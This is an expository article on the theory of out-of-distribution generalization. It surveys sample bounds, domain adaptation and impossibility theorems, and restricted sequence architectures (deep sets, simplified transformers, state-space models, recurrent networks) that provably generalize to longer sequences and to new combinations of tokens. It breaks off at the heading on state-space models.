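# Out-of-distribution generalization from restricted hypothesis classes: structured classes and classes with a bounded cover

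## Hypothesis classes, capacity and the training support

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a trained model to give correct outputs on inputs unlike any in its training data. A network that has learned to add lists of at most ten numbers generalizes out of distribution if it also correctly adds lists of fifty. The training data alone don't determine whether it will, because many functions give the right sum for every short list but differ on long ones. Mathematical work on the problem therefore studies the set of functions from which training picks one. If that set is small enough, or has the right form, any function in it that fits the training data must also be correct on the other inputs.

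This set is the learner's hypothesis class, usually written H. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a buyer who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. The buyer decides in advance to consider only rules of the form "tasty if the colour lies in this range and the softness in that one". The class consists of these rules, one for each rectangle in the plane of colours and softnesses. A neural network's architecture also defines a class. It fixes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and every setting of the parameters gives one function in the class. Capacity is a general term for how rich a class is. Measures of capacity include the number of functions in the class, the VC dimension and the covering number (both explained below), and cruder quantities such as the depth of a network.

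### Risk, realizability and the classical sample bound

Comparing functions requires a loss, a number that grows with the distance between a prediction and the true label. The expected risk of a function h is its average loss over the distribution that generates the inputs, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]. A learner with a finite sample cannot compute this average, so it minimizes the average loss on the sample instead. Most results in this field also assume realizability, which means that H contains the true function f that produces the labels, so some member of the class has zero risk.

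Under these assumptions, the basic theorem for finite classes has a short proof. Suppose h gives the wrong label on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it labels m independent examples all correctly is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over all such functions in the class, the chance that any of them fits the sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of functions in the class. So if m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function that fits the sample has error at most ε. For a class of a million functions, with ε and δ both 0.01, about 1,840 examples are enough, and doubling the size of the class adds only about 70 more.

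Infinite classes need another measure of size. A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every way of labelling them. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules on a line, "yes if x is below a", have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two points "no" and the larger "yes". Intervals have VC dimension 2 and the papaya rectangles 4. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) gives a class with a single parameter w, "yes if sin(wx) is at least 0", whose VC dimension is infinite.

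The classical result for realizable problems is that the number of examples needed grows like d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state that, up to constants, a learner needs at least (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and that (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε suffice. The upper bound holds for every input distribution, but it assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

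Petersen and Zech give the example of someone who never buys coffee for less than one euro, and so has no data on cheap coffee and cannot learn how good it is. The bound still holds, because this person is unlikely to choose cheap coffee in future, so mistakes about it hardly count. But the bound is of no use if the same person has to rate cheap coffee. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "cat or dog" and the rule "cat or dog, swapped if the pixel is not red" fit the data equally well, and no classical theorem gives a reason to prefer the first on an image with a yellow pixel.

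Aaronson and colleagues extend the classical argument to training and test distributions that differ. They define ρ as the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events with test probability at least ε. The classical proof then still works with ερ in place of ε. If one of these events is ten times rarer in training than in the test, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. If the test gives probability ε or more to inputs that never occur in training, ρ is zero and the required sample is infinite.

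The same limit applies to bounds made specifically for sequence models. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2024) proves bounds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that do not get worse as the input gets longer. These bounds limit the gap between the loss on a sample and the expected loss on the distribution the sample was drawn from. Longer training documents therefore do not by themselves require a larger sample, but the bounds give no guarantee for a model trained on sequences of ten tokens and tested on sequences of twenty.

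### The training support

The training support is the region of inputs that can occur under the training distribution. In this field, "out of distribution" means that test inputs may lie entirely outside that region. Much of the older literature on distribution shift instead assumes that the test support lies within the training support and that only the frequencies of inputs change.

The inputs that the training support must contain depend on the hypothesis class. For a countably infinite set of inputs, *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives one sample size that works for any fixed test distribution, provided the class is finite and every input has positive probability in training. This is possible because any two distinct functions in the class differ on some input, training will eventually sample that input, and there are only finitely many pairs to separate. A companion theorem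 shows that the guarantee can fail for every learner once the support omits some inputs, even if the support is still infinite. So however large the support is, it must include the inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers two smooth, simple processes that are nearly indistinguishable inside the observed window but differ beyond it. The paper gives a lower bound for telling them apart that holds with the same constants for every hypothesis class containing both. Smoothness does not help, because it only constrains how the output changes between nearby inputs, and the test inputs are not near the training inputs. The two remedies are to widen the window until the difference shows or to choose a class that excludes one of the processes. An unrestricted class always contains such pairs, so every positive theorem in this field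 begins by restricting the class.

### Length and compositional generalization

For sequences, the standard definitions come from Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*. An input is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, each a vector of numbers, and the label at position t is a function of everything so far, yₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ). The label might be a running sum, a running product, or simply the next token, as in a language model. Training sequences have length up to T. The learner minimizes the expected risk added up over positions,

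R(h; T) = E[ℓ(h(x₁), y₁)] + E[ℓ(h(x₁, x₂), y₂)] + … + E[ℓ(h(x₁, …, x_T), y_T)],

where ℓ is the squared error.

A model achieves length generalization if, after training on sequences of length up to T, it has zero error on sequences of every length from the same source. It achieves compositional generalization if it has zero error on the uniform distribution over all sequences of length T in which each position has a value it can take in training. These sequences may include combinations of values that do not occur in training.

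Ahuja and Mansouri use multiplication as their example. The model receives pairs (x₁, x₂) of numbers between 0 and 1 and must return x₁ at the first position and x₁x₂ at the second, so T = 2. The training pairs all satisfy |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| ≤ ½. They fill a diamond that touches each side of the unit square at its midpoint and covers half the area. Every value between 0 and 1 occurs in training for both x₁ and x₂, but some combinations are missing. The pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) lie in the diamond, while (0.9, 0.9) does not, because its two distances from ½ add up to 0.8. The compositional test covers the four corner triangles outside the diamond. A model passes if its outputs are correct everywhere in these corners, which includes returning 0.81 as the product for (0.9, 0.9).

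The length test uses longer sequences. The model gets a third number, then a fourth, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and must output the product of all the numbers so far, such as 0.27 for (0.5, 0.9, 0.6). The first two numbers still come from the diamond, since the sequences come from the original source. Neither test includes the other, so a proof for one does not automatically cover both.

### Four sequence architectures

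The theorems concern four families of models. In the simplest form, used here, each model has one layer that gathers information from the sequence and one nonlinear map ω that turns the result into an output. Together these two layers form a block, and a model's depth is its number of blocks.

| Architecture | Output at position t |
|---|---|
| Deep set | ω( Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ) ) |
| Simplified causal transformer | ω( (1/t) Σⱼ ψ(xₜ, xⱼ) ) |
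| State-space model | ω(sₜ), with sₜ = Λsₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ |
| Recurrent network | ω(sₜ), with sₜ = σ(Λsₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ) |

The sums run over j from 1 to t, and s₀ is zero. A deep set encodes each token separately with a map ψ and adds up the codes, so the order of the tokens doesn't matter. Multiplication of positive numbers has this form, with the logarithm for ψ and the exponential for ω. In the transformer, ψ compares the current token xₜ with each token up to and including itself and weights that token's contribution by the result; "causal" means that the transformer uses no later tokens. This simplified formula covers attention with sigmoid or linear weights. It excludes softmax attention, which standard transformers use and in which the weights at each position must add up to one, and it omits layer normalization.

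State-space models and recurrent networks instead use a hidden state sₜ, a fixed-size vector that serves as a running summary and is updated with each new token through the matrices Λ and B. In the table, they differ only in σ, a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, which the recurrent network applies at every step. Proofs that compare a learned model with the true function use the same form for both, with ω and ψ for the learned maps and ρ and φ for the true ones.

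### Why the proofs assume unlimited data

The risk R(h; T) is an expectation, and most of these proofs assume the learner minimizes it exactly, as if it had seen infinitely many training sequences. No real learner can do this, but the assumption isolates one kind of error. Learning theory ordinarily splits a model's error into approximation error, because the class may lack a good function, and estimation error, because a finite sample may lead the learner to choose the wrong one. Realizability removes approximation error, and unlimited data removes estimation error. If the model still errs on a longer sequence, the only remaining cause is that the training region did not determine the function outside it.

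Under both assumptions, the true function f has zero risk, so every minimizer also has zero risk and agrees with f on the training support, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. A theorem must then show that every minimizer, including those that gradient descent would never find in practice, also agrees with f on the test region. This makes the guarantees stricter than an engineer needs, but they are also weaker in that they do not give the number of sequences a real learner would need to come close to the ideal one.

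### Covering numbers and Lipschitz continuity

The VC dimension applies to functions with yes/no outputs. For functions with numerical outputs, the usual measure of capacity is the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions, or of parameter settings, such that every member of the class lies within a given distance r of one of them. For example, if a class has a single parameter between −1 and 1 and r is 0.25, the four points −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 are enough, because every value in the range is within 0.25 of one of them. If distance is measured by the largest difference in any one parameter, a grid of 16 points is enough for two parameters in the same range, and a grid of 4¹⁰ points, a little over a million, is enough for ten. In general, Petersen and Zech show that q parameters between −B and B need at most (B/r)^q points under this distance, with B/r rounded up to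 a whole number, so the number needed is finite but can grow exponentially with q.

Turning a cover of the parameters into a cover of the functions requires Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz in its parameters, with constant L, if changing the parameters by r changes the output by at most L·r for every input. A cover of the parameters with radius r then gives a cover of the functions with radius L·r. For the functions θx with x between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the four slopes above represent the whole class to within 0.25. If x can be as large as 10, L is 10 and the same precision requires 40 slopes.

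For sequences, the size of the cover can grow with length. If a model multiplies the sum of its tokens by θ, and each token is again between 0 and 1, the sum can be as large as t at length t. The constant is then t and the cover needs 4t functions, which is 40 at length 10 and 400 at length 100. No finite number is enough for all lengths together. If the model instead multiplies the average of the tokens by θ, the constant stays at 1 and four functions are enough for every length. The factor 1/t in the transformer formula has this effect.

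### Two kinds of restriction

Realizability and limited capacity are two of the three conditions in a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues (2023) about when transformers generalize to longer inputs. The third is that the training data are diverse, meaning that no shorter program fits the training distribution but fails outside it. Ahuja and Mansouri consider this requirement too strong to assume, so they replace it with conditions on token support and sequence length. In what follows, diversity means how much of the input space, or how wide a range of lengths, the training distribution covers.

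A structured class limits capacity by restricting the form of the functions, for instance to one block with a simple output map, or to a hidden state of the same size as each token. Training sequences of two or three tokens can then suffice for both length and compositional generalization, provided the tokens vary enough. The learned internal representation also provably equals the true one up to a linear map. A bounded-cover class limits capacity by requiring one finite cover to work for all sequence lengths, but it leaves the form of the functions largely open and allows many blocks. Ahuja and Mansouri's guarantee for such classes applies only to length generalization, allows a small error at each length, and begins at a threshold length T₀ that is finite but may be very large.

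## Why an unrestricted class gives no guarantee

Suppose a model learns to add lists of up to ten numbers. Let f be the true sum, and let h return the sum for lists of up to ten numbers and the sum plus 5 for longer lists. Both functions fit every training example, so if the hypothesis class contains both, no amount of training data can distinguish them. Ahuja and Mansouri use this construction to show that unrestricted versions of all four architectures have no guarantee of generalizing to longer sequences. In general, h equals f on sequences up to the training length T and f + c on longer ones, where c is any nonzero constant. Like f, h has zero training risk, R(h; T) = 0, but its squared error at every longer length is c².

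Training at length 20 lets the learner reject h, which changes at length 11, but an unrestricted class also contains a function that changes at length 21. The same problem arises at every training length, so such a class has no finite threshold length.

### How the architectures can express the offset

The argument needs the class to contain h as well as f. For deep sets, Ahuja and Mansouri take the class of all functions that don't depend on the order of the tokens. This class contains h because the offset depends only on length. To build h directly, let the token encoder ψ output one extra coordinate that always equals 1. The sum of this coordinate over the sequence is the length t, so the output map ω can compute f from the other coordinates and add c whenever t exceeds T. Since lengths are whole numbers, ω can raise the offset smoothly from 0 at T to c at T + 1.

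If ψ ignores the current token, the simplified transformer becomes a deep set that averages its codes instead of adding them, and Ahuja and Mansouri adapt the argument from there. Averaging makes the sequence length harder to recover, because a coordinate that always equals 1 averages to 1 at every length. If every sequence starts with a marker token, ψ can return 1 for the marker and 0 for all other tokens, and ω can recover the length t from the average, 1/t. Without a marker, a sequence that repeats a single token has the same average at every length, so the model cannot add a constant to its output on long sequences of this kind without also changing its training predictions. It can still be wrong on almost all other long sequences. For example, if tokens are single numbers and T = 1, the average of the squares minus the square of the average is zero for a one-token sequence and positive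 for any sequence with two different tokens, so ω can add this quantity to its output without changing any training prediction.

For state-space models, Ahuja and Mansouri rely on an earlier result that a model with large enough matrices can approximate a sequence-to-sequence map as closely as desired up to some length. A hidden state with room for fifty tokens can store the last fifty, and an unrestricted ω can compute any function of them, including one that changes at length 11. The offset then covers only a limited range of lengths, such as 11 to 50, but this is enough to break length generalization. Similar approximation results hold for recurrent networks.

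The same construction works for unseen combinations. In the multiplication example, h returns the product for pairs inside the training diamond and the product plus c in the four corners outside it. Requiring h to be continuous doesn't prevent this, because the offset can start at zero on the edge of the diamond and grow with the distance outside it. With an offset of c·(|x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| − ½), for example, h returns 0.81 + 0.3c for the pair (0.9, 0.9).

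### Every minimizer must be correct

Ahuja and Mansouri's theorems for structured classes cover every minimizer of the training risk, so they hold for any optimizer and any initial weights, as long as training reaches the minimum. For the same reason, a guarantee of this kind is false if even one minimizer fails to generalize out of distribution.

The "f plus a constant" argument shows that the class contains a bad solution, but not that training finds it. A large network can therefore generalize every time someone trains it, even though its class gives no guarantee. Ahuja and Mansouri prove only that bad solutions exist. They point out that a fuller account of failure would exhibit bad solutions that gradient descent can reach, and they leave this to future work. They also leave open whether the training procedure's bias toward certain solutions allows shorter training sequences than their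 theorems require.

### An experiment with a real offset

Ahuja and Mansouri also trained high-capacity models on a task in which the true labelling function adds a constant offset once sequences exceed a critical length. For deep sets, the labels followed an ordinary deep set up to length 5, and the function added 0.2 at longer lengths. For transformers, it added 0.1 beyond length 10. The models had more hidden layers than the networks that generated the labels so that they could express the offset, unlike models in tests where the target lies outside the class. Ahuja and Mansouri trained each model twice, once only on sequences below the critical length and once on sequences that extended beyond it.

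| Model | Training lengths | Loss below the critical length | Loss beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep set | Short only | 0.0007 | 0.007 ± 0.001 |
| Deep set | Short and long | 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.0003 |
| Transformer | Short only | 0.00001 | 0.01 ± 0.003 |
| Transformer | Short and long | 0.0006 | 0.006 ± 0.003 |

For deep sets, short training gives a loss of 0.007 beyond the critical length, ten times the loss below it, and longer training reduces this to 0.002. The improvement is less clear for transformers, where longer training lowers the loss beyond the critical length only from 0.01 to 0.006 and the error ranges overlap. Even after longer training, this loss is still ten times the loss below the critical length. The transformer therefore seems to have learned the offset only in part, although Ahuja and Mansouri count this as successful generalization.

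They attribute the failures after short training to a bias towards simplicity, where the learner picks the function without an offset and continues it. The size of the transformer's error fits this explanation. If the loss is an average over output coordinates, leaving out an offset of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01, which is the measured value. The same calculation for the deep set gives 0.04, well above the measured 0.007, so the missing offset alone doesn't explain that figure.

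In the experiment, the true function has an offset and the learner continues without it, whereas in the counterexample the true function has no offset and the bad solution adds one. The short-trained models' data gave no information about the offset, so the results confirm that the data do not determine the continuation and that a preference for simple functions can be wrong. The results are not evidence that training would add an offset when the true function has none. If anything, they suggest it would not, and some researchers base guarantees on learners that favour simple functions.

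Aaronson and colleagues trace the underlying puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed it in 1946. In their version, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue. "Green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to our vocabulary, in which it can be defined without a date. Goodman pointed out that people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Similarly, which functions count as simple for a network depends on how its parameters represent them.

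### The weight ratio

Older theories of distribution shift try to bound the test error by comparing the training and test distributions. Aaronson and colleagues' extension of the classical sample bound does this with the weight ratio ρ, the smallest ratio of training to test probability among events with test probability at least ε. They take this ratio from *Domain adaptation* (Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner, 2012). For a class with VC dimension d, the extended bound requires, up to a constant, d/(ερ) · log(1/(δερ)) examples.

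The factor ερ appears because a function that errs on at least a fraction ε of test inputs must also err on at least a fraction ερ of training inputs, and a large enough training sample will probably include one of those errors. If ρ is zero, this lower bound is zero, which is true of every function.

In the multiplication example, suppose the training pairs are uniform over the diamond and the test pairs are uniform over the square. The corners have test probability ½ and training probability 0, so ρ is zero for every ε up to ½. At ε = 0.6, the worst event consists of the corners plus a fifth of the diamond. Its training probability is 0.2, so ρ is ⅓. Given enough data, the bound can therefore guarantee an error of at most 60%, but never one of 50% or less. In length generalization, if all test sequences are longer than T, they have training probability zero, so ρ is zero at every ε and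 the bound gives no guarantee at all.

### A discrepancy that depends on the class

The weight ratio considers all events, including many that no function in the class could ever get wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the distributions only where functions in the class can disagree. For a pair h and h′ of yes/no functions, take the probability that they disagree on a training input and the probability that they disagree on a test input. Let D be the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs in the class. (Their own measure, the HΔH-divergence, is 2D.) Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in the class achieves. Then every h in the class satisfies

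err_test(h) ≤ err_train(h) + D + λ.

The proof compares h with h*, the function that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the probability that h and h* disagree on a test input. That probability exceeds their disagreement on training inputs by at most D, and their disagreement on training inputs is at most err_train(h) + err_train(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

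This bound doesn't need the two supports to overlap, and if the class has finite VC dimension, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D. Under realizability λ is zero, so for a function that fits the training distribution the bound is just D. But an unrestricted class contains pairs of functions that agree on every training input and disagree on every test input, so D is 1 and the bound allows a test error of up to 100%. Aaronson and colleagues make the same objection with cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel changes colour. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the discrepancy to arbitrary loss functions, so it also covers numerical outputs. Two functions can agree in training but differ by a constant c on longer sequences, where the squared loss between them is c². If the class allows every c, the discrepancy has no upper limit.

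Restricting the class can lower D, but D can still be large when a learner would generalize well. For example, a class might contain only two functions, which disagree on 1% of training inputs and on all test inputs. With a few hundred training examples, a learner can almost certainly identify the correct function, and the test error is then zero. D is still 0.99, because it includes pairs that a learner can distinguish using the training data. To prove that every minimizer generalizes, it is enough to consider pairs that agree on the whole training support.

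### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in general, a learner cannot do better than these bounds, even with any finite number of labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs. The paper considers three assumptions: that D is small, that λ is small, and that the labelling rule is the same in training and test (covariate shift). By the bound above, the first two together are enough for learning. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

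To show that λ must be small, they place a thousand training inputs and a thousand test inputs at alternating points on a line, and let the class consist of threshold rules. Every interval contains almost equal shares of the two sets, so D is 0.001. All training labels are "no", and the test labels are either all "yes" or all "no". In either case, a single labelling rule can fit both sets, because no point belongs to both. The learner sees the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, its test error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. This is the "f plus a constant" argument, with the test labels flipped instead of a constant added.

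The theorem on D uses a similar construction. The training inputs cover the line from 0 to 1 and are labeled "yes" except between 0.97 and 0.99. The test inputs all lie above 0.99, at points absent from training. A threshold at 0.97 mislabels 1% of training inputs and labels the whole test region "no", while a threshold at 1 mislabels 2% and labels the test region "yes". Whichever test label is correct, one of these rules does well on both distributions, so λ is at most 0.02, but the learner cannot tell which rule it is.

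A similar example shows that a common remedy, giving more weight to training inputs that resemble the test inputs, can fail. In this example, re-weighting moves the threshold from 0.97 to 1, which lowers the error from nearly 100% to nearly zero if the test labels are "yes" but raises it by the same amount if they are "no". Re-weighting is also limited in length generalization, because no weighting of ten-token sequences produces a twenty-token sequence.

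These examples use separate supports, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if each missing point had a tiny training probability, because a finite sample would still almost always miss the points that matter. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total sample needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate and with a small class that contains the target.

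Training on several distributions does not necessarily help either. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a digit-recognition task in which every training distribution shows the digit 0 on red and the digit 1 on blue, while the test distributions swap the colours. A learner cannot tell from the training data whether the task is to recognize digits or colours. To obtain a guarantee, the paper assumes a limit on how much more a useful feature can vary in unseen distributions than in the available ones, and this example violates any such limit.

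A small class is not enough by itself. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1, yet if all training inputs lie below ½ and are labeled "yes", every threshold from ½ upwards fits them perfectly. These rules disagree about inputs above ½, even when one of them is the true function. A restriction helps here only if it relates a function's values outside the training support to its values inside it.

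## Sequence models restricted to one block or a fixed state size

A deep set uses the same map ψ for every token, so a token has the same code in a short training sequence as it does in a longer sequence or alongside tokens it never appeared with in training. Ahuja and Mansouri use similar links between training and test sequences to prove six theorems: two for deep sets, two for transformers, one for state-space models, and one for recurrent networks. In each theorem, assuming realizability and unlimited data, every minimizer of the training risk is correct on all longer sequences and all new combinations of tokens.

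The table lists the main conditions. Each token has n coordinates. "One layer" means the output map has the form ω(z) = σ(Az), a matrix followed by an invertible activation such as the sigmoid. A "smooth invertible" map has a continuous derivative, and so does its inverse.

| Theorem | Model | Output map | What the training data must cover | Shortest training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep set | One layer | Every value of each token | 1 |
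| 2 | Deep set | Smooth invertible | Every pair of token codes, over an unbounded range | 2 |
| 3 | Transformer | One layer | Every pair of tokens | 2 |
| 4 | Transformer | Smooth invertible, ω(0) = 0 | Every pair of attention codes, over an unbounded range | 3 |
| 5 | State-space model | Smooth invertible | Every first token, over an unbounded range | 2 |
| 6 | Recurrent network | One sigmoid layer | Any region with an interior | 2 |

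### Deep sets with a one-layer output map

A small case shows how the proof of Theorem 1 works. Suppose the true function returns the sum of the squares of its tokens, and the training pairs fill the diamond from the multiplication example. The class contains all functions of the form g(x₁) + g(x₂) with g differentiable. A function with zero training risk satisfies

g(x₁) + g(x₂) = x₁² + x₂²

for every pair in the diamond. Differentiating with respect to x₁ removes g(x₂) and shows that the slope of g at x₁ is 2x₁. Every value of x₁ between 0 and 1 occurs somewhere in the diamond, so this holds on the whole interval, and integrating gives g(x) = x² + C. Putting this back into the equation gives 2C = 0, so g(x) = x². The learner's output at the corner (1, 1), which is outside the diamond, must then be 2. For the longer sequence (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) it must be 2.43.

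Multiplication works the same way as long as no factor is zero. If the outputs have the form exp(g(x₁) + g(x₂)) and match the product on the diamond, taking logarithms gives g(x₁) + g(x₂) = ln x₁ + ln x₂. The same steps then give g(x) = ln x, so the model returns 0.81 for (0.9, 0.9) and 0.27 for (0.5, 0.9, 0.6).

In the general theorem, tokens have n coordinates between 0 and 1, and the sum passes through a matrix and an activation. Let A be the matrix in the true output map and A′ the learned one; a prime marks learned matrices from here on. Zero training risk guarantees only that the true and learned functions agree outside a set of probability zero. To remove this exception, Ahuja and Mansouri assume that the training support is regular closed, meaning that it consists of its interior and that interior's boundary. The diamond is regular closed, but would not be if an isolated point were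 added beside it. If two functions with continuous derivatives agree almost everywhere on a regular closed set, then they and their derivatives agree everywhere on it.

For every training sequence of length T, then,

σ(A′ Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ)) = σ(A Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)).

Because σ is invertible, the expressions inside it must be equal:

A′ Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ) = A Σⱼ φ(xⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to one token removes all the other terms, so A′ψ and Aφ have the same derivatives at every value the token can take. Each token can take every value in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, so the difference A′ψ(x) − Aφ(x) does not change along any coordinate and must be a constant C. Adding this up over the T tokens gives T·C = 0. Hence A′ψ(x) = Aφ(x) for every token x, and for a sequence of any length t with tokens in the cube,

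h(x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(A′ Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ)) = σ(A Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)) = f(x₁, …, xₜ).

The calculus is necessary only if the training risk includes just the label at position T. Here it also includes the label at position 1, where the sum has a single term, so the equation gives A′ψ(x) = Aφ(x) directly. Training on single tokens is then enough, because the class already fixes how tokens combine and the learner only has to learn what each token contributes.

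The one-layer output map also cannot produce the offset from the earlier counterexample, because it can only multiply the token count by a fixed weight. A weight that changes the output at length 11 also changes it at length 10, where the output would no longer match the training data.

### Linear identification

The equation A′ψ(x) = Aφ(x) also relates the model's learned code ψ to the true code φ. If A′ has a left inverse, a matrix that undoes it, then ψ is a linear function of φ. This is called linear identification. The learned code may rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates of the true code, but it cannot transform them nonlinearly.

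An early version of the paper by Ahuja and Mansouri describes this linear relationship as necessary for length and compositional generalization. The later version adds the condition on A′. Without it, ψ can have an extra coordinate that A′ multiplies by zero. That coordinate can be any function of the token, and the predictions are still correct on every sequence. So a model can generalize without linear identification if its codes can hold information that the output map discards.

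### Deep sets with any smooth invertible output map

Theorem 2 drops the one-layer form and allows any smooth invertible ω. The proof looks at the map a(z) = ω⁻¹(ρ(z)), which turns a true sum of codes into the learned sum. Sequences of length 1 give ψ(x) = a(φ(x)). Sequences of length 2 then give

a(φ(x)) + a(φ(y)) = a(φ(x) + φ(y)).

If the two codes can take any pair of values α and β, this becomes a(α) + a(β) = a(α + β). A continuous function with this property is linear. Linearity follows first for whole-number multiples, since a(2α) = a(α) + a(α), then for fractions, and by continuity for all real multiples. An invertible linear transformation M therefore maps the true codes to the learned ones, and ω(Mz) = ρ(z) for every z. Both models then give the same output on any longer sequence.

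The more general output map requires stronger assumptions. The codes must have exactly as many coordinates as the label, because an invertible smooth map cannot change the number of coordinates. This leaves no spare coordinate for counting tokens. The training data must also contain every pair of codes, including the corners of the square that could be missing in Theorem 1, so new combinations only begin with the third token.

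Finally, Ahuja and Mansouri require the codes to range over all real values, although the tokens lie between 0 and 1. A φ that is continuous on the closed cube is bounded there, so it cannot satisfy this condition. Instead, φ must grow without limit towards the edge of the cube, as ln(x/(1 − x)) does.

In length generalization, sums of bounded codes over longer sequences can leave the range in which the learner has seen the output map, and invertibility alone does not determine how the map continues. Suppose the true function adds up numbers between 0 and 1, and T = 2, so the sums in training never exceed 2. Let the learned output map be ω(z) = z up to 2 and z + (z − 2)² above it. This map is smooth and invertible, and it fits every training sequence, but for (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) it returns 3.19 instead of 2.7.

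### One-block transformers

Theorem 3 applies to the simplified transformer, in which ψ depends on pairs of tokens. The theorem keeps the one-layer output map and requires every pair of positions to jointly take all values in [0, 1]²ⁿ.

With labels at the first two positions, the proof is short. At position 1 the model compares the token with itself, which gives A′ψ(x, x) = Aφ(x, x). At position 2 it averages two terms,

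A′ψ(x₂, x₂) + A′ψ(x₂, x₁) = Aφ(x₂, x₂) + Aφ(x₂, x₁),

where the factor ½ has cancelled. Subtracting the equation for x₂ with itself leaves A′ψ(x₂, x₁) = Aφ(x₂, x₁) for every pair in the training support. If the learner sees labels at only one position i, which must be at least 2, Ahuja and Mansouri again differentiate with respect to an earlier token. Integrating back then leaves a term C(xᵢ) that can depend on the current token, and adding up the i contributions gives i·C(xᵢ) = 0.

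Training pairs must cover their whole range because ψ can treat each pair differently. In the diamond, 0.9 and 0.8 both occur but never together, so for any output, the class contains a function that fits the training data and gives this pair that output. When training sequences have two tokens, the theorem therefore covers generalization only to longer sequences.

With three tokens, new combinations become possible. Suppose each token is a number between 0 and 1, and training includes all triples whose sum is between 1 and 2, which fill two-thirds of the unit cube. Any two values occur together in training, since some third number brings the sum into range. For example, 0.9 and 0.9 occur with every third number up to 0.2. The triple (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) does not occur, but the model's output for it depends only on ψ(0.9, 0.9), which the training data determine.

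Theorem 4 allows any smooth invertible output map, as Theorem 2 does for deep sets, but with more conditions. The average leaves out the current token, ω(0) must be 0, and training sequences need at least three tokens. At length 2 the average has one term, which gives ψ(x, y) = a(φ(x, y)) with a = ω⁻¹∘ρ as before. At length 3 it has two, so

½a(α) + ½a(β) = a(½α + ½β).

Together with a(0) = 0, this again implies that a is linear. The two codes must cover all pairs of real vectors, so the problem with continuous functions on a closed cube arises again. Ahuja and Mansouri believe a smaller range would be enough and conjecture that the average may include the current token. A smaller range looks more plausible here than for deep sets, because the average stays within the range the individual codes span, however many are averaged.

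The same arguments cover models with several attention heads. If the output map has one layer, the heads' outputs are extra coordinates of ψ. If the output map is invertible, a matrix combines the heads' outputs into a single code before the sum, and the proof treats that code as ψ.

### Relative positions

The transformers so far ignore word order. To include it, Ahuja and Mansouri use a different ψ for each distance between two tokens. The restricted class is then no longer enough for generalization, because training sequences of length T contain no tokens T or more positions apart and so cannot determine how such tokens interact. The theorem for this case therefore assumes that tokens at least T_max positions apart do not interact, and requires T ≥ T_max. For example, if tokens up to 49 positions apart interact, T_max is 50 and the training sequences need at least 50 tokens. With an invertible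 output map, the corresponding theorem covers only length generalization and requires the training data to contain every combination of tokens.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes the same gap in trained attention models. The models had to retrieve the token exactly two positions away. They had one attention head and used rotary position encoding, a common scheme in which the attention score depends on positions only through the distance between them. With linear attention, models of width 64 and 128 fitted the distances in training but made errors at unseen ones, while a model of width 16 could not pick out the target at all. The paper attributes the errors at unseen distances to the score being a sum of cosines with more adjustable terms than there are distances in training. Many such sums fit the data, and the one training selects is generally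 far from zero at new distances.

Softmax attention changed this result. Its weights must add up to one, which ties the scores at all positions together, so the target's weight depends on a margin that stays the same at every length. In the trained models, the cosine similarity between the average query and the average key, rotated to the target distance, was 0.83 to 0.92 with softmax and below 0.11 in absolute value with linear attention at the two larger widths. So on this task, softmax attention, which Ahuja and Mansouri's theorems leave out, extrapolated better than linear attention, which they cover. The result concerns the solutions that training finds, though, and does not show that every softmax model that fits the data is correct.

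### State-space models

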